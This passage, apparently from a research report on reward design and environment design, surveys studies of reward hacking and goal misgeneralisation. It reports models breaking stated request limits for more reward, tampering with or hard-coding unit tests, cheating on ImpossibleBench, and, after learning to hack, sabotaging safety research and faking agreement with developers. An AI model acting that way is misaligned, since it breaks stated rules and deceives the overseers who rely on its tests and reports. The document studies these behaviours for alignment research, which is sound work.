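Whether the minimum is prohibitive depends heavily on the numbers. If V is 0.5 and b is 0.01, D is about 2.3 bits. If a is also one in a billion, the proxy needs at least 2.3 billion bits, or about 290 megabytes. That is too much to write by hand but small compared with the text that language models train on. Marklund and colleagues get a far larger figure by supposing that specifying one outcome, a complete record of future prompts, data and logs, might take terabytes, and that the designer would need to specify millions or billions of outcomes. However, D is the number of bits needed to pick out *some* safe outcome, which can be far fewer than the bits needed to describe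 one completely. For D to reach terabytes, b would have to be a decimal with trillions of zeros after the point. Marklund and colleagues say that b is close to zero in the cases they have in mind, but they don't estimate it.

The theorem also assumes that the values of different outcomes are independent, so the agent learns nothing about one from another. A second version groups outcomes into clusters, assumes perfect generalisation within each cluster and none between them, and gives a minimum of the same form. Human preferences are surely more regular than that, since an owner who minds a dirty rug probably minds a dirty sofa too.

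Marklund and colleagues say their theorem also doesn't cover objectives that people keep correcting while the agent works, or systems that developers train for a while and then freeze. They claim in the abstract that the results cover any objective from modern industrial AI development, but concede in the conclusion that a frozen system isn't explicitly optimising such an objective when people use it. They also prove that for any amount of information, however small, some proxy and some limit on the agent's optimisation give a better result than the harmless baseline. This "Goldilocks' law" guarantees that a safe and useful level of capability exists, but doesn't specify that level.

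The argument therefore gives good reason to distrust a fixed objective when an agent maximises it without limit. How far it applies to a trained language model depends on whether training produces such an agent.

### Whether the reward becomes the agent's goal

Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, argues that training an agent with reward does not in general make it seek reward. In the simple learning method from the rug example, the robot never observes the reward, which only determines how far each update moves the policy. Turner likewise describes reward as strengthening whatever computations led to it. If a person presses a button to reward a robot for putting rubbish in a bin, the training strengthens the habits of recognising rubbish, picking it up and carrying it to the bin. Even if the robot later works out that the button causes these updates, its training so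 far has not strengthened a habit of seeking the button, so Turner sees no particular reason for it to start.

Turner defines a *reward optimiser* as an agent that reliably prefers getting reward without completing the task to completing the task without getting reward. This definition makes the claim testable.

Training selects for agents that get high reward, but Turner argues that it selects just as strongly for everything that goes with high reward. If an agent is rewarded only for reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object in training, then selection equally favours seeking the goal, seeking red things and seeking reward. An agent that learned to seek red things may fail when the colours change, which is a case of goal misgeneralisation. Similarly, evolution selected for reproductive fitness, yet people don't make fitness their overriding aim.

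Theorems also show that some learning methods converge on the policy with the highest reward. Turner replies that the theorems require the agent to try everything, and a real agent that did so would soon destroy itself. This is a fair answer for an agent in the open world but not for the rug robot, which has two routes and tries both.

Turner limits the essay to learning methods like the robot's, which adjust a policy directly without planning from a model of the world, and admits that it doesn't analyse what changes when the agent starts as a pretrained language model. That is a serious gap, because such a model has read a great deal about rewards and tests before this training begins. Olli Järviniemi, reviewing the essay, agreed that an agent doesn't pursue reward by definition, but later added that various forms of reward-seeking are very likely, citing Claude Sonnet 3.7's hacking of unit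 tests as a real example. Turner also describes disagreeing with Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher, over a talk in which, by Turner's account, Bengio presented trained agents as reward maximisers. One commenter suspected that Bengio was describing what the training process searches for, while Turner was describing what the resulting agent pursues.

Turner's narrow point seems right that knowing what training selects for isn't enough to tell us what the agent will pursue in a new situation. Seeing a model hack unit tests isn't enough either, because it may tamper with them because it wants the score or out of a habit formed when tampering earned reward. The difference hardly matters for predicting whether a loophole in training will lead to hacking, but it matters a lot for the catastrophe Marklund and colleagues describe, which requires an agent that keeps maximising the proxy in every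 situation.

### When the instructions and the reward disagree

A language model's task is specified by its written instructions as well as its reward, and the two may conflict. Shen (2026), in *Shortcuts and Boundaries*, built training tasks with such a conflict. In one, the model had to complete computing jobs using its own resources and a limited number of requests to an outside service. The instructions contained the limit, and the model could complete the jobs without exceeding it. But nothing stopped it from making extra requests, which let it finish more work and so get more reward.

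Shen trained a 4-billion-parameter model under each of two rewards, keeping the instructions and environment the same. One reward scored only the work, while the other also subtracted 1 for any attempt that broke a rule at any point.

| Result in 48 attempts with the limit in force | Before training | Reward for work only | Reward with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broke the limit and beat every rule-abiding score | 12.5% | 70.8% | 0% |
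| Broke the limit at all | 27.1% | 75.0% | 8.3% |
| Work done (1 is the maximum) | 0.675 | 0.908 | 0.689 |

The model learned to break a clearly stated rule when breaking it earned more reward, and the penalty prevented this. In theory, as with the rug, the penalty works if it exceeds the gap between the best reward for breaking the rule and the best reward for keeping it. The penalised model did less work, but most of the work it stopped doing was unauthorised. When Shen raised the limit, the same model used the higher limit and reached 0.965.

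In another of Shen's tasks, the reward depended on reports about a software repair. Training on that reward alone raised the reported score towards its maximum, while the amount of actual repair fell. This is the same kind of specification gaming as in the Lego block example, whereas the extra requests produced real output by forbidden means.

The penalty is a limited remedy. Shen's environments had a record of every action and a precise check for each rule, so no violation went undetected, but most workplaces have neither. And when Shen introduced the penalty only after the model had learned to break the rules, it only partly undid the habit.

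### Changing only the instructions

Developers who can't fix a reward that conflicts with their instructions can rewrite the instructions to permit the bad behaviour the reward encourages. In *inoculation prompting*, which is based on this idea, the prompt explicitly asks for that behaviour during training. Afterwards, the model gets ordinary prompts, and developers hope it has learned to misbehave only when asked.

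*Inoculation Prompting* (Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues, 2025) tested this with models that learned by imitating example answers, without any reward. The examples were identical in both conditions, so only the wording of the prompts differed. In one experiment, the example answers cheated on programming problems by hard-coding the answer to the visible test. Some prompts included a sentence asking for code that would pass the visible test but fail on anything else. Models trained with such a sentence later cheated less and solved more problems properly than models trained without it. With two of the four sentences tested, one model was better at programming after training than before, although every example it learned from cheated. Irrelevant instructions, such as a ban on the programming language C#, worked much worse, so the benefit did not come merely from using different prompts in training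 and testing.

Similar effects appeared for flattery, toxic replies and a misleading pattern in restaurant reviews. Sentences that drew out more of the bad behaviour before training generally protected better, with correlations from 0.57 to 0.90. This fits the explanation that training has less to change in the model if the prompt already accounts for the answer. But it doesn't fit well with the result for Qwen 2, which the sentences protected even though none of them made the untrained model cheat.

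The method is also fragile. In the flattery experiment, the instruction "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked, but replacing "Behave" with "Respond" made it far less effective. Developers have to know the bad behaviour in advance, and the protection may weaken with longer training. Two of the six models became more willing to misbehave on request.

Wichers and colleagues left reinforcement learning to later work. In November 2025, MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic addressed it in *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL*. According to Jose and Stastny's description of the study in *Shallow Beliefs* (2026), models trained on coding environments with exploitable tests learned to hack the tests, and then misbehaved far outside coding. They sabotaged AI safety research, reasoned about harmful goals and faked agreement with their developers'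 aims. Researchers call this spread from a narrow fault to broad misconduct *emergent misalignment*. Of the remedies tested, a system prompt that presented the hacking as acceptable most reliably prevented the wider misconduct, though the models still hacked the tests.

Jose and Stastny repeated the comparison with a public model, Llama 3.3 70B. They made the tests for 103 programming problems wrong, so that an honest solution would fail. The prompt included hints about possible hacks, such as ending the program before any test ran. In some runs they also told the model that passing the tests was the only goal and that reward hacking counted as "aligned behavior in this case". The reward and the problems stayed the same.

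They then measured misconduct with ten scores, eight of them from an automated auditor that put the model through varied scenarios. In another test, the model could frame a human colleague to increase its own influence. Over five runs without the added sentences, the models that learned to hack had average misconduct scores between 0.25 and 0.36. With the sentences, models also learned to hack, but their scores stayed very close to those of models that had never learned to hack.

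By the criterion used earlier to separate task from environment, those sentences change the stated task, because they make hacking a test count as a success instead of a failure. They probably have an effect because the same act means something different under each prompt. A model that learns to hack when it isn't supposed to is also learning to behave like a cheat, and Jose and Stastny suppose that ordinary training text already links cheating with other bad conduct.

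The comparison isolates the effect of wording less well than the one with fixed examples, because in reinforcement learning the model produces its own attempts. A prompt that permits hacking can make the model start hacking sooner, so the two groups learn from different attempts as well as different wording.

Jose and Stastny also tried teaching the model the same message beforehand, by training it on about 56,000 artificial documents that presented reward hacking as compatible with good behaviour. They then ran the same reinforcement learning without the added sentences. The model now described reward hacking favourably, even when challenged. But after learning to hack, it scored between 0.37 and 0.55 for misconduct, worse than the models that had received no such message, whereas putting the permission in the prompt during training had worked.

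These findings rest on one model and one set of problems, and not everyone has reproduced them. Golechha and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, whose work Jose and Stastny cite, found no measurable benefit from inoculation prompting in the models they tested. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) raises the separate worry that common remedies can hide emergent misalignment behind triggers in the context instead of removing it. A model might then pass every test with ordinary prompts and still misbehave when a deployer's prompt happens to contain the trigger.

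## What changes when the environment is built differently

A designer can also change the environment and leave the reward alone. Farsang and Szegletes (2021), in *Importance of Environment Design in Reinforcement Learning*, illustrate this with a version of the can-collecting robot. Searching earns 1, waiting and recharging earn 0, and being rescued earns −3. β is the probability that a low battery lasts through a search. When the battery is low, recharging is the best action for most values of β, but searching is best if β is high enough. With a discount factor of 0.9 and a 30 per cent chance that a full battery is still full after a search, the switch occurs at a β of about 0.87, according to their equations. A better battery can therefore make the robot search instead of recharge, even though the rewards are the same.

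### Influencing an agent that one cannot redesign

The robot's maker can choose its battery, but its owner usually can't change the hardware. Zhang, Chen and Parkes (2009) model this situation in *A General Approach to Environment Design with One Agent*. An *interested party* wants an agent, such as a website visitor or a robot with fixed hardware, to behave in a certain way and can make limited changes to its environment. Most AI researchers design an agent for a given environment, but in this model the agent is fixed and the interested party changes its surroundings.

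The model has four main parts:

- The *agent function* f takes the environment e and the agent's preferences and capabilities, written θ, and gives the decisions the agent might make. The box-pushing robot's function gives the quickest route to the goal.
- The *admissible changes* are those the interested party is able and willing to make. They always include doing nothing. An owner might move a rug but not a wall.
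- The *environment transition function* gives the new environment, e′, that results from making a change Δ to e.
- The *goal function* G gives the value to the interested party of what the agent then does, and can subtract the cost of the change.

If the owner knows θ, she looks for the admissible change with the highest G. When several decisions are equally good for the agent, she assumes that it will make the one she likes least. Suppose she puts chairs on the short route to make it longer. If they add two steps, both routes take 8 steps and she has to assume that the robot will still cross the rug, so she needs to add three.

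If she doesn't know θ, she can make a change, watch what the agent does, and rule out every θ that doesn't fit. Zhang, Chen and Parkes combine this with a binary search over the values of G. With n candidates for θ, their method gets within κ of the best achievable value in at most

⌈log₂⌈(G_max − G_min)/κ⌉⌉ + n

rounds. For ten candidates, a goal that ranges over 8 points, and a κ of 1, that is 13 rounds.

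The method requires the agent function to stay the same while the owner experiments. The agent must also ignore how its behaviour will affect her later changes, or it might act to get the room that suits it. The model defines "environment" broadly enough that a teacher's gold stars count as a change to it, whereas in this report they would count as a reward.

### The actor and the designer

Saisubramanian and Zilberstein apply the idea to side effects. Their *actor* is the robot, which plans for its assigned task and has no information about the damage it does. Their *designer* is typically the user, who can see the damage and rearrange the room. The two share only some sample routes and a description of the environment, such as a map.

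They then alternate between planning and shaping:

1. The robot computes its best policy for the current map and gives the designer sample routes.
2. The designer estimates the damage, and stops if it is tolerable.
3. Otherwise, the designer picks the change with the largest reduction in damage minus cost, and updates the map.
4. The robot plans again. If it can no longer finish its task, or its return has fallen by more than an agreed *slack*, the designer undoes the change and tries another.

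The process also ends when no remaining change is worth making. The robot can still finish its task, and the damage will be no worse than at the start, but it may be more than the user wanted to tolerate.

A change to the environment is *policy-preserving* if the robot follows the same policy before and after it. Saisubramanian and Zilberstein prove that a change is policy-preserving whenever it affects only features that the policy doesn't depend on. The robot's state leaves out the rug, so covering or removing the rug doesn't affect the robot's choices. This omission caused the damage, but it also makes the problem easy to fix, because the robot needs no retraining and its old safety tests still apply.

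In the box-pushing simulation, the designer could choose from 24 changes, such as covering the rug, moving a vase into a corner, or blocking access to both. When the robot could have avoided the damage by taking another route, the designer needed at most five sample routes to find a policy-preserving change that prevented the damage. A search limited to three varied changes did about as well as the full search.

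Saisubramanian and Zilberstein compared this with a method in which a person approves or rejects the robot's actions. Banning only the rejected actions did no better than leaving the robot alone, because the robot could replace one harmful action with another. The feedback helped more when a learned model extended it to new situations.

The same paper also describes a simulation of cars that drive fast through potholes. The passenger receives a penalty of 2 when the car drives fast through a shallow pothole, and the road authority receives a penalty of 2 for filling it, so filling it for a single trip has no net benefit. But the repair benefits every car that passes afterwards. With up to 300 cars, shaping the environment reduced the damage substantially, while the feedback method required somebody to oversee each car.

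In both simulations, a program acted as the designer and had access to the harm and the cost of every change. Saisubramanian and Zilberstein did not test whether its choices match people's judgment, leaving that for later work, but they asked people whether they would make such changes at all. They recruited 500 people online for a preliminary questionnaire, invited 300 of them to the main survey, and kept 180 valid responses for each domain.

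| Answer | Household robot | Self-driving car |
|---|---|---|
| Would tolerate the side effect | 76.66% | 87.77% (bumpy ride); 57.22% (hard braking) |
| Trust in the system unaffected | 52.22% | 50.55% |
| Willing to modify the environment | 74.45% (lay a protective sheet) | 92.5% (install a pothole sensor) |
| Of those willing, would pay for it | 64.39% ($10) | 62.04% ($50) |

Multiplying the last two rows shows that about 48 per cent of all respondents would pay for the sheet and 57 per cent for the sensor. The purchases were hypothetical, so actual behaviour could differ. The 92.5 per cent is also weak evidence that people would rearrange their surroundings for a machine's benefit, because the sensor detects potholes and limits the car's speed, which most people would probably regard as an improvement to the car.

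Saisubramanian and Zilberstein's method depends on their assumption that the side effects are undesirable but not safety-critical. It prioritizes finishing the task over preventing damage, and it starts only after the designer has noticed the damage. This is acceptable when the robot might dirty a rug, but not when it might injure someone. Even their example of deep potholes, which can damage the car, seems close to the limit.

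### A sheet, a barrier or a penalty

In the box-pushing simulation, removing the rug costs 0.4 per unit of area, while covering it or blocking access to it costs 0.2 per unit. Suppose the owner's rug covers two units and a barrier would also need two. The routes and the value of the dirt are the same as before.

| Repair | Route | Steps | Dirt | Cost of the change | Owner's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
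| None | Over the rug | 6 | 5 | 0 | −11 |
| Protective sheet | Over the sheet | 6 | 0 | 0.4 | −6.4 |
| Removing the rug | Across the bare floor | 6 | 0 | 0.8 | −6.8 |
| Penalty of 5 | Round the rug | 8 | 0 | Retraining | −8, less retraining |
| Barrier | Round the rug | 8 | 0 | 0.4 | −8.4 |

The sheet is best because it stops the dirt without making the robot take the longer route. Its cost per delivery also falls with use, to 0.04 over ten deliveries. The barrier forces the robot to take the 8-step route, as the penalty does, but the owner also has to pay for the barrier. In the earlier case where a sofa lengthens the detour to 14 steps, her total is −14.4 with the barrier, −11 with the penalty and still −6.4 with the sheet.

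The designer's formula gives the sheet and the barrier the same score, 4.6, because each removes 5 units of damage for a penalty of 0.4 and the formula leaves out the robot's time. Only the slack, which is the allowed drop in the robot's return, protects that time. The barrier lowers the return from −6 to −8, so with a slack of 0, as in the main box-pushing experiments, the designer would have to remove it. A slack of 2 would allow it.

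The penalty has different limits. It works only if someone can change the reward, which the owner usually can't do, and if the robot can detect the rug. If carpet covers the whole floor, every route crosses it, so a penalty can't help, but a sheet can. A penalty also affects only where the robot tries to go. Saisubramanian and Zilberstein's robot slips sideways one time in ten, so it may end up on the rug while trying to pass beside it.

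The penalty's advantage is that its effect can travel with the robot. If the owner moves house, a robot that has learned to go round rugs can do the same in the new one, provided the rugs there look enough like those in its training. The sheet protects only the rug it covers, so somebody has to notice the new rug and cover that too. But if she keeps the house and replaces the robot, the sheet still protects the rug. A penalty that the maker adds in training also affects every robot it sells, including those in homes where nobody minds a dirty rug.

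### Changes in training and changes in use

Laying a sheet in the owner's sitting room after the robot has been trained keeps the rug clean, even though the robot makes the same moves. Changing the environment during training can produce a different policy, because it affects which attempts the agent makes and therefore which scores it learns from. *Cultivating Desired Behaviour* treats this as a form of teaching. The teacher changes how the environment responds to the learner's actions, and weighs the size of these changes against how close the learner comes to the policy the teacher wants.

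The same barrier can have different effects depending on when someone puts it up. Saisubramanian and Zilberstein's robot computes a new route whenever the map changes, so it goes round a barrier in the sitting room. A robot with a finished learned policy might keep pushing against a barrier if it had never encountered one in training. If every training room had a barrier along the rug, the robot would learn to go round but would never experience crossing the rug. Once the barrier was gone, it might keep to its old route or head straight for the goal, and the maker couldn't tell which from its training scores.

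It is also hard to predict from one agent how a change in training will affect another. When Park and colleagues began every training attempt from the same position, their robot hand learned nothing, but a four-legged robot did slightly better, scoring −17 instead of −45.

### The coin at the end of the level

A training environment can also leave an agent with the wrong goal even when the reward is right. In *goal misgeneralisation*, an agent remains competent in a new environment but pursues a goal that matched the intended one only in training. The standard example uses CoinRun, a video game introduced in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018). The player starts at the far left of each level and has to get past obstacles to reach a coin at the far right, which gives the only reward.

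In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained an agent on this game and then tested it with the coin in random places. The agent still avoided the obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. Collecting the coin and moving right had earned the same reward throughout training, and moving right was apparently easier to learn.

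A program generated each training level with a different layout, but the coin was always in the same place, so this variety didn't help to separate the two goals. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin randomly in just 2 per cent of the training levels, the results improved greatly. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment and found that agents trained with coins spread evenly over the last 20 per cent of the level could collect coins anywhere.

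A test score alone can hide the problem. In a replication, *CoinRun* (2023), the trained agent appeared partly successful because it collected the misplaced coin in 59.13 per cent of levels, but it made no attempt to seek the coin out. A baseline agent collected it in 55.50 per cent, and the trained agent's small advantage may have come only from being better at avoiding monsters and lava.

Features other than position can also mislead an agent. In another experiment, Langosco and colleagues rewarded an agent for reaching a yellow line in a maze, then gave it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem 89 per cent of the time. The agent could not tell from training whether colour or shape mattered, and more mazes with yellow lines would not have helped.

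The CoinRun agent can see the coin and respond to it in each level, whereas the earlier rug robot sensed only its own position. This difference helps explain why so few unusual levels were enough.

### Generating the training levels

Somebody has to suspect that the coin's position matters before they can add the right 2 per cent of levels. Several researchers have instead tried to automate the choice of training levels. In *Learning to Design Games* (2018), a program learns to design mazes that minimise the score of an agent learning to solve them.

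A maze with no way to the goal satisfies this aim perfectly. *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (Dennis, Jaques and colleagues, 2020) adds a second agent to prevent this. The program that designs the mazes is rewarded with the second agent's score minus the first agent's. This difference estimates the first agent's *regret*, which is how far it falls short of the best possible score. If reaching the goal is worth 1, the program gets 0 − 0 = 0 for an impossible maze and 1 − 1 = 0 for a maze both agents solve. It gets 1 only for a maze that the second agent solves and the first doesn't. The mazes therefore become harder as the first agent improves, but the program has no incentive to make them impossible.

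On some levels, regret can't be reduced to zero, for example because the agent can't see which of two doors leads to the goal. *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Beukman, Coward and colleagues, 2024) showed that the program can keep choosing such levels, so that learning stagnates although the agent could still improve on others. The paper proposed a refined method that lets the agent keep learning.

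Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, connected this work to the problem of the coin. They consider a true goal and a *proxy* goal that usually calls for the same behaviour. Suppose scores run from 0 to 1, and the goals call for different behaviour in a fraction α of the training levels. An agent that pursues only the proxy loses at most 1 in each of those levels and nothing in the rest, so its average score is at most α below the best possible. If α is no greater than ε, and training stops once the agent is within ε of the best score, the resulting agent may pursue the proxy.

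Training to minimise worst-case regret avoids this in theory. If the agent observes the level fully and its regret is at most ε on every level, it scores within ε of the best possible on any mix of levels, including the mix it meets in use.

In the experiments, a simulated mouse had to find cheese in mazes, or collect keys and open chests. When training levels were drawn at random, the mouse pursued the wrong goal in two of the three games until the right and wrong goals required different behaviour in about 10 per cent of those levels. In the third game, about 1 per cent was enough. So the 2 per cent that worked in CoinRun isn't a general rule.

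Choosing levels by estimated regret usually worked with a smaller share of informative levels, but every method that used a practical estimate of regret failed when those levels became rare enough. In the game with keys and chests, the most flexible of these methods did worse than choosing levels at random. It estimated the best possible score from the agent's best score so far, and the agent seldom scored well on the informative levels.

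With exact regret, calculated by solving each maze, the same method succeeded whenever training included any informative levels. But exact regret isn't available for most practical tasks. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also assume that the reward is correct in the unusual levels, but point out that a reward may well be wrong in such cases.

### Training environments for language models

Developers of language models also have to decide which environments to train in. *RLVE* tested the effect of adding more environments by training four models on collections of different sizes and measuring their performance in 50 environments kept out of training. Larger collections consistently gave better results. A single environment can already generate unlimited problems, so adding more problems of the same kind does not replace adding new environments. *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language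 Models* (2026), a survey, gives the likely reason: if generated environments are too alike, an agent may learn their surface patterns instead of skills that work elsewhere.

Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, asked which kinds of environment help most. They trained versions of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, each in one of four text environments, and tested each version in the other three. They scored each environment for how much information the model has to process at each step and how much planning it requires.

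| Training environment | Task | Information | Planning | Performance elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop | Find a product to buy | 3063 | 33.9 | Medium |
| Sokoban | Push a box to a target on a grid | 3114 | 44.0 | High |
| ALFWorld | Do household jobs | 1572 | 42.0 | Low |
| SciWorld | Do laboratory experiments | 2851 | 43.5 | High |

Training in Sokoban, an abstract puzzle, prepared agents better for SciWorld's laboratory than training in ALFWorld, a household simulation. This suggests that realism matters less than one might expect, but with only four environments, many other differences between them could explain the result.

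Liu and colleagues' experiment with distractions is better evidence because it changed only the environment. They added small amounts of irrelevant text to what the model observed in training, while keeping the instructions and the standard of success the same, and this consistently improved performance in other environments.

In the preliminary experiments, more training in one environment made models worse in others, so much of the improvement comes from preserving abilities that training would otherwise damage. Choices outside the environment mattered too. Letting the model reason step by step during training helped preserve its performance in other environments, even when it didn't help with the training task. Training on worked examples beforehand protected the model's performance on the kinds of task the examples covered but made it worse at other kinds.

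All these studies of language models measure success in new environments, not goals. A model trained in the shop may do badly in the laboratory only because it doesn't know how to do the experiment. To detect goal misgeneralisation, researchers would need to find something that always accompanied success in training, separate the two, and see which one the model pursues, as Langosco and colleagues did with the coin.

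## Dividing an outcome between the task and the environment

Suppose the box-pushing robot has dirtied the rug, causing damage of 5. Its maker could have put a penalty for dirt in the reward, and its owner could have covered the rug. If they have to share the bill, it would help to know how much of the damage came from the task and how much from the environment.

### Two faults and one rug

In the *bare-rug case*, the damage depends on the two choices like this:

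| Damage | Bare rug | Covered rug |
|---|---|---|
| Reward omits the dirt | 5 | 0 |
| Reward has a penalty of 5 | 0 | 0 |

A *but-for cause* is something without which the outcome would not have happened. Both choices qualify here because correcting either one would have saved the rug. The maker and the owner can therefore each correctly say that the other could have prevented all the damage. Each choice made a difference of 5, so the two differences add up to 10, twice the actual damage.

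In the *blocked-route case*, nobody can cover the rug, but furniture may block the way round it. When it does, even a robot with the penalty crosses the rug, because it has to deliver the box.

| Damage | No way round | Way round |
|---|---|---|
| Reward omits the dirt | 5 | 5 |
| Reward has a penalty of 5 | 5 | 0 |

If both faults are present, correcting only one leaves the damage at 5. Neither fault is therefore a but-for cause, and the two differences add up to 0, even though the dirt has causes. Chockler and Halpern describe the same problem in *Responsibility and Blame*, using an election that a candidate wins 11–0. The votes decided the result, but changing any one of them would not have changed who won.

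### Degrees of responsibility

Chockler and Halpern get round this by letting other facts change first. They count how many changes it would take, at a minimum, before the outcome depended on the factor in question. If the answer is k, the factor's *degree of responsibility* is

1/(k + 1)

and a factor that isn't a cause at all gets 0. In the 11–0 election, five other voters would have to switch before any one supporter's vote became decisive, so each supporter has a degree of 1/6. If the candidate wins 6–5, every supporter's vote is already decisive and each has a degree of 1.

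In the bare-rug case, the damage already depends on each choice, so k is 0 and each choice has a degree of 1. In the blocked-route case, the reward matters only once we open a way round, and the furniture matters only once we correct the reward, so k is 1 and each fault has a degree of 1/2. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (Halpern, 2014) gives the same numbers for a forest fire after a lightning strike and an arsonist's match. Each has a degree of 1 if the wood is so wet that a fire needs both, and 1/2 if either would have been enough.

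These degrees can't be used as shares of responsibility because they don't have to add up to 1. They total 2 in the bare-rug case and 6 in the 6–5 election. They also don't depend on the amount of damage, so they would be the same if the rug were worth a thousand times more. Halpern calls the formula "admittedly a naive definition" and suggests that 1/2ᵏ might sometimes fit our intuitions better. The two formulas agree when there are two faults, but if any one of three faults would have been enough, each would get 1/4 instead of 1/3. A high degree also doesn't imply that anyone deserves blame, because the definition deliberately leaves out what people intended and what else they could have done.

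### Shares that add up

In 1953, the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed a way to divide a joint result. Applied to faults, the method starts with none, adds them one at a time, and attributes to each the resulting increase in damage. Each fault's share is its average increase over every possible order.

| Case | Which fault comes first | Charged to the reward | Charged to the environment |
|---|---|---|---|
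| Bare rug | Reward | 0 | 5 |
| Bare rug | Environment | 5 | 0 |
| Blocked route | Reward | 5 | 0 |
| Blocked route | Environment | 0 | 5 |

The average is 2.5 for each fault in both cases, so the three methods give these results:

| Method | Bare rug (task, environment) | Blocked route (task, environment) |
|---|---|---|
| But-for difference | 5 and 5 | 0 and 0 |
| Degree of responsibility | 1 and 1 | 1/2 and 1/2 |
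| Shapley share | 2.5 and 2.5 | 2.5 and 2.5 |

The methods disagree because they measure different things. The but-for test compares what happened with what would have happened after one correction, and does not use the cell with no faults. The degree of responsibility measures how far the situation was from one in which a single correction would have worked. Shapley's method starts from the cell with no faults, and its shares must add up to the total damage. Because the two faults are symmetrical in both tables, their shares must be equal in each.

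That equal split does not show whether someone must fix one thing or both, which is the fact that matters most for prevention. One correction is enough in the bare-rug case, but the blocked-route case needs two.

*Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms* (Jiang and Naumov, 2025) uses a stricter test, under which someone is responsible for an outcome only if they could have prevented it whatever anyone else did. By this test, both the maker and the owner are responsible in the bare-rug case, and neither is in the blocked-route case. The paper's real example of a case where neither party is responsible is clemency for death row prisoners in many US states, where a board and the governor must both agree. If both refuse, neither could have saved the prisoner alone.

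Their test also depends on who acts first. Suppose the reward omits the dirt and the owner has left a way round the rug, so the omission is the only but-for cause. If the maker wrote the reward before the owner furnished the room, the maker couldn't have guaranteed a clean rug, because the owner might have blocked the way. The owner couldn't have guaranteed one either, given that reward, so nobody is responsible by this test. If the owner furnished the room first and the maker knew about it, the maker is responsible for the same damage.

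### What the faults are compared with

All of these calculations compare the actual reward and room with better ones, which someone has to choose. Suppose the maker's realistic alternative was a penalty of 1 instead of 5, which is too small to keep the robot off the rug. Leaving out the penalty then makes no difference to whether a bare rug gets dirty, and every method assigns all of the damage to the environment.

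It is also unclear whether leaving a rug bare is a fault, since most people do it. If we take the bare rug as the starting point, the omission is the only departure, and Shapley's method assigns all 5 to the task. If instead the omission is standard in such robots and the manual tells owners to cover their rugs, the bare rug is the only departure, and the method assigns all 5 to the environment, even though the table of damage is the same.

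Halpern tries to deal with this by ranking situations according to how normal they are. Only alternatives at least as normal as what actually happened can show that something was a cause. Normality covers what is common, what is morally proper and what people have agreed on. For example, a seat belt that breaks in a fatal crash can count as a cause of the death if it fell below the legal standard, but if it met the standard, we would attribute the death to the force of the crash. On this approach, the bare rug is not a cause if covering rugs would be odd. Halpern acknowledges that a modeller could defeat any causal claim by choosing a convenient ranking.

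This makes the division partly circular. We wanted the shares in order to decide who should answer for the damage, but to calculate them we first need a view about what the maker and the owner should each have done.

The result also depends on how many choices we count. Suppose one person laid the rug on the robot's usual route and another left it bare. The damage then requires three choices, and Shapley's method assigns 5/3, or about 1.67, to each. The task's share falls from 2.5 to about 1.67, although the reward and the room are unchanged. A developer could therefore shrink its own share just by listing more people who helped shape the environment.

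### Whether true shares exist

In *The Analysis of Variance and the Analysis of Causes* (1974), the biologist Richard Lewontin criticised attempts to divide human traits between genes and environment, arguing that some outcomes can't be divided into shares among their causes. If two people build a wall by laying bricks, we can count the bricks each laid. But if one mixes the mortar and the other lays the bricks, we have no such way to measure how much of the wall is due to each. The philosopher Elliott Sober took up the problem in *Apportioning Causal Responsibility* (1988).

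The condition for separate shares is that the causes add, meaning that each has the same effect whatever the other is doing. Suppose an omission from the reward always costs 5 in dirt and an uneven floor always costs 2 in scratches. Damage of 7 then divides into 5 and 2, and the but-for test and Shapley's method agree. We can measure how far a case departs from this pattern with an *interaction* term:

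damage with both faults − damage with the first alone − damage with the second alone + damage with neither

The interaction is 7 − 5 − 2 + 0 = 0 for the dirt and scratches, 5 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 5 for the bare-rug case, and 5 − 5 − 5 + 0 = −5 for the blocked route. With two faults, each fault's Shapley share is the damage it does alone plus half the interaction. That gives each fault 0 + 2.5 = 2.5 in the bare-rug case and 5 − 2.5 = 2.5 for the blocked route. No fact about the robot or the rug justifies using half rather than some other fraction.

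The best reply is that people who have to share a cost need a rule even when no fact settles the shares. Shapley's rule is the only one that meets four conditions: the shares add up to the total, a factor that never matters has a share of zero, factors with the same effects have equal shares, and a factor's share of two separate harms combined is the sum of its shares of each. On this view, 2.5 is a fair share to assign to the omission, not a fact about how much the omission contributed.

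This seems a good defence of the rule, but anyone who uses it has to accept Lewontin's point. It also depends on the assumption that factors with the same effects deserve the same treatment, which is doubtful when one person could have covered the rug for 0.4 and the other would have had to retrain a robot. Once we have settled the alternatives, the entries in the table don't depend on any such assumption. They show what each correction would have achieved, so they are a better guide to prevention than the shares.

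### Coding tasks with no honest solution

The rug tables come from simple arithmetic, but filling in the cells for language models takes experiments. In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) altered the tests in existing coding benchmarks to conflict with the written specification. In one version they changed a single expected result, and in the other they added a test that contradicted an existing one. No honest solution can pass, so they counted every pass as cheating. One set of 103 problems asks for single functions, and another of 349 involves whole software repositories.

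They varied the wording of the instructions on the single functions with contradictory tests. The looser prompts told the agent to follow the specification and not to modify the tests. The strictest also told it to look critically at the tests, to stop and explain if it found a flaw, and not to fit its code to the tests. By the criterion used earlier to separate task from environment, this changes the task, because stopping to report a faulty test now counts as a success. GPT-5's cheating rate fell from over 85 per cent to 1 per cent, and the rate for o3, another OpenAI model, fell from over 85 per cent to 33 per cent. The wording did not significantly affect how well the models solved the original problems.

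The same kind of change had much less effect in the repositories:

| GPT-5's cheating rate, contradictory tests | Looser wording | Strict wording |
|---|---|---|
| Single functions, no tools | Over 85% | 1% |
| Whole repositories, with tools | 66% | 54% |

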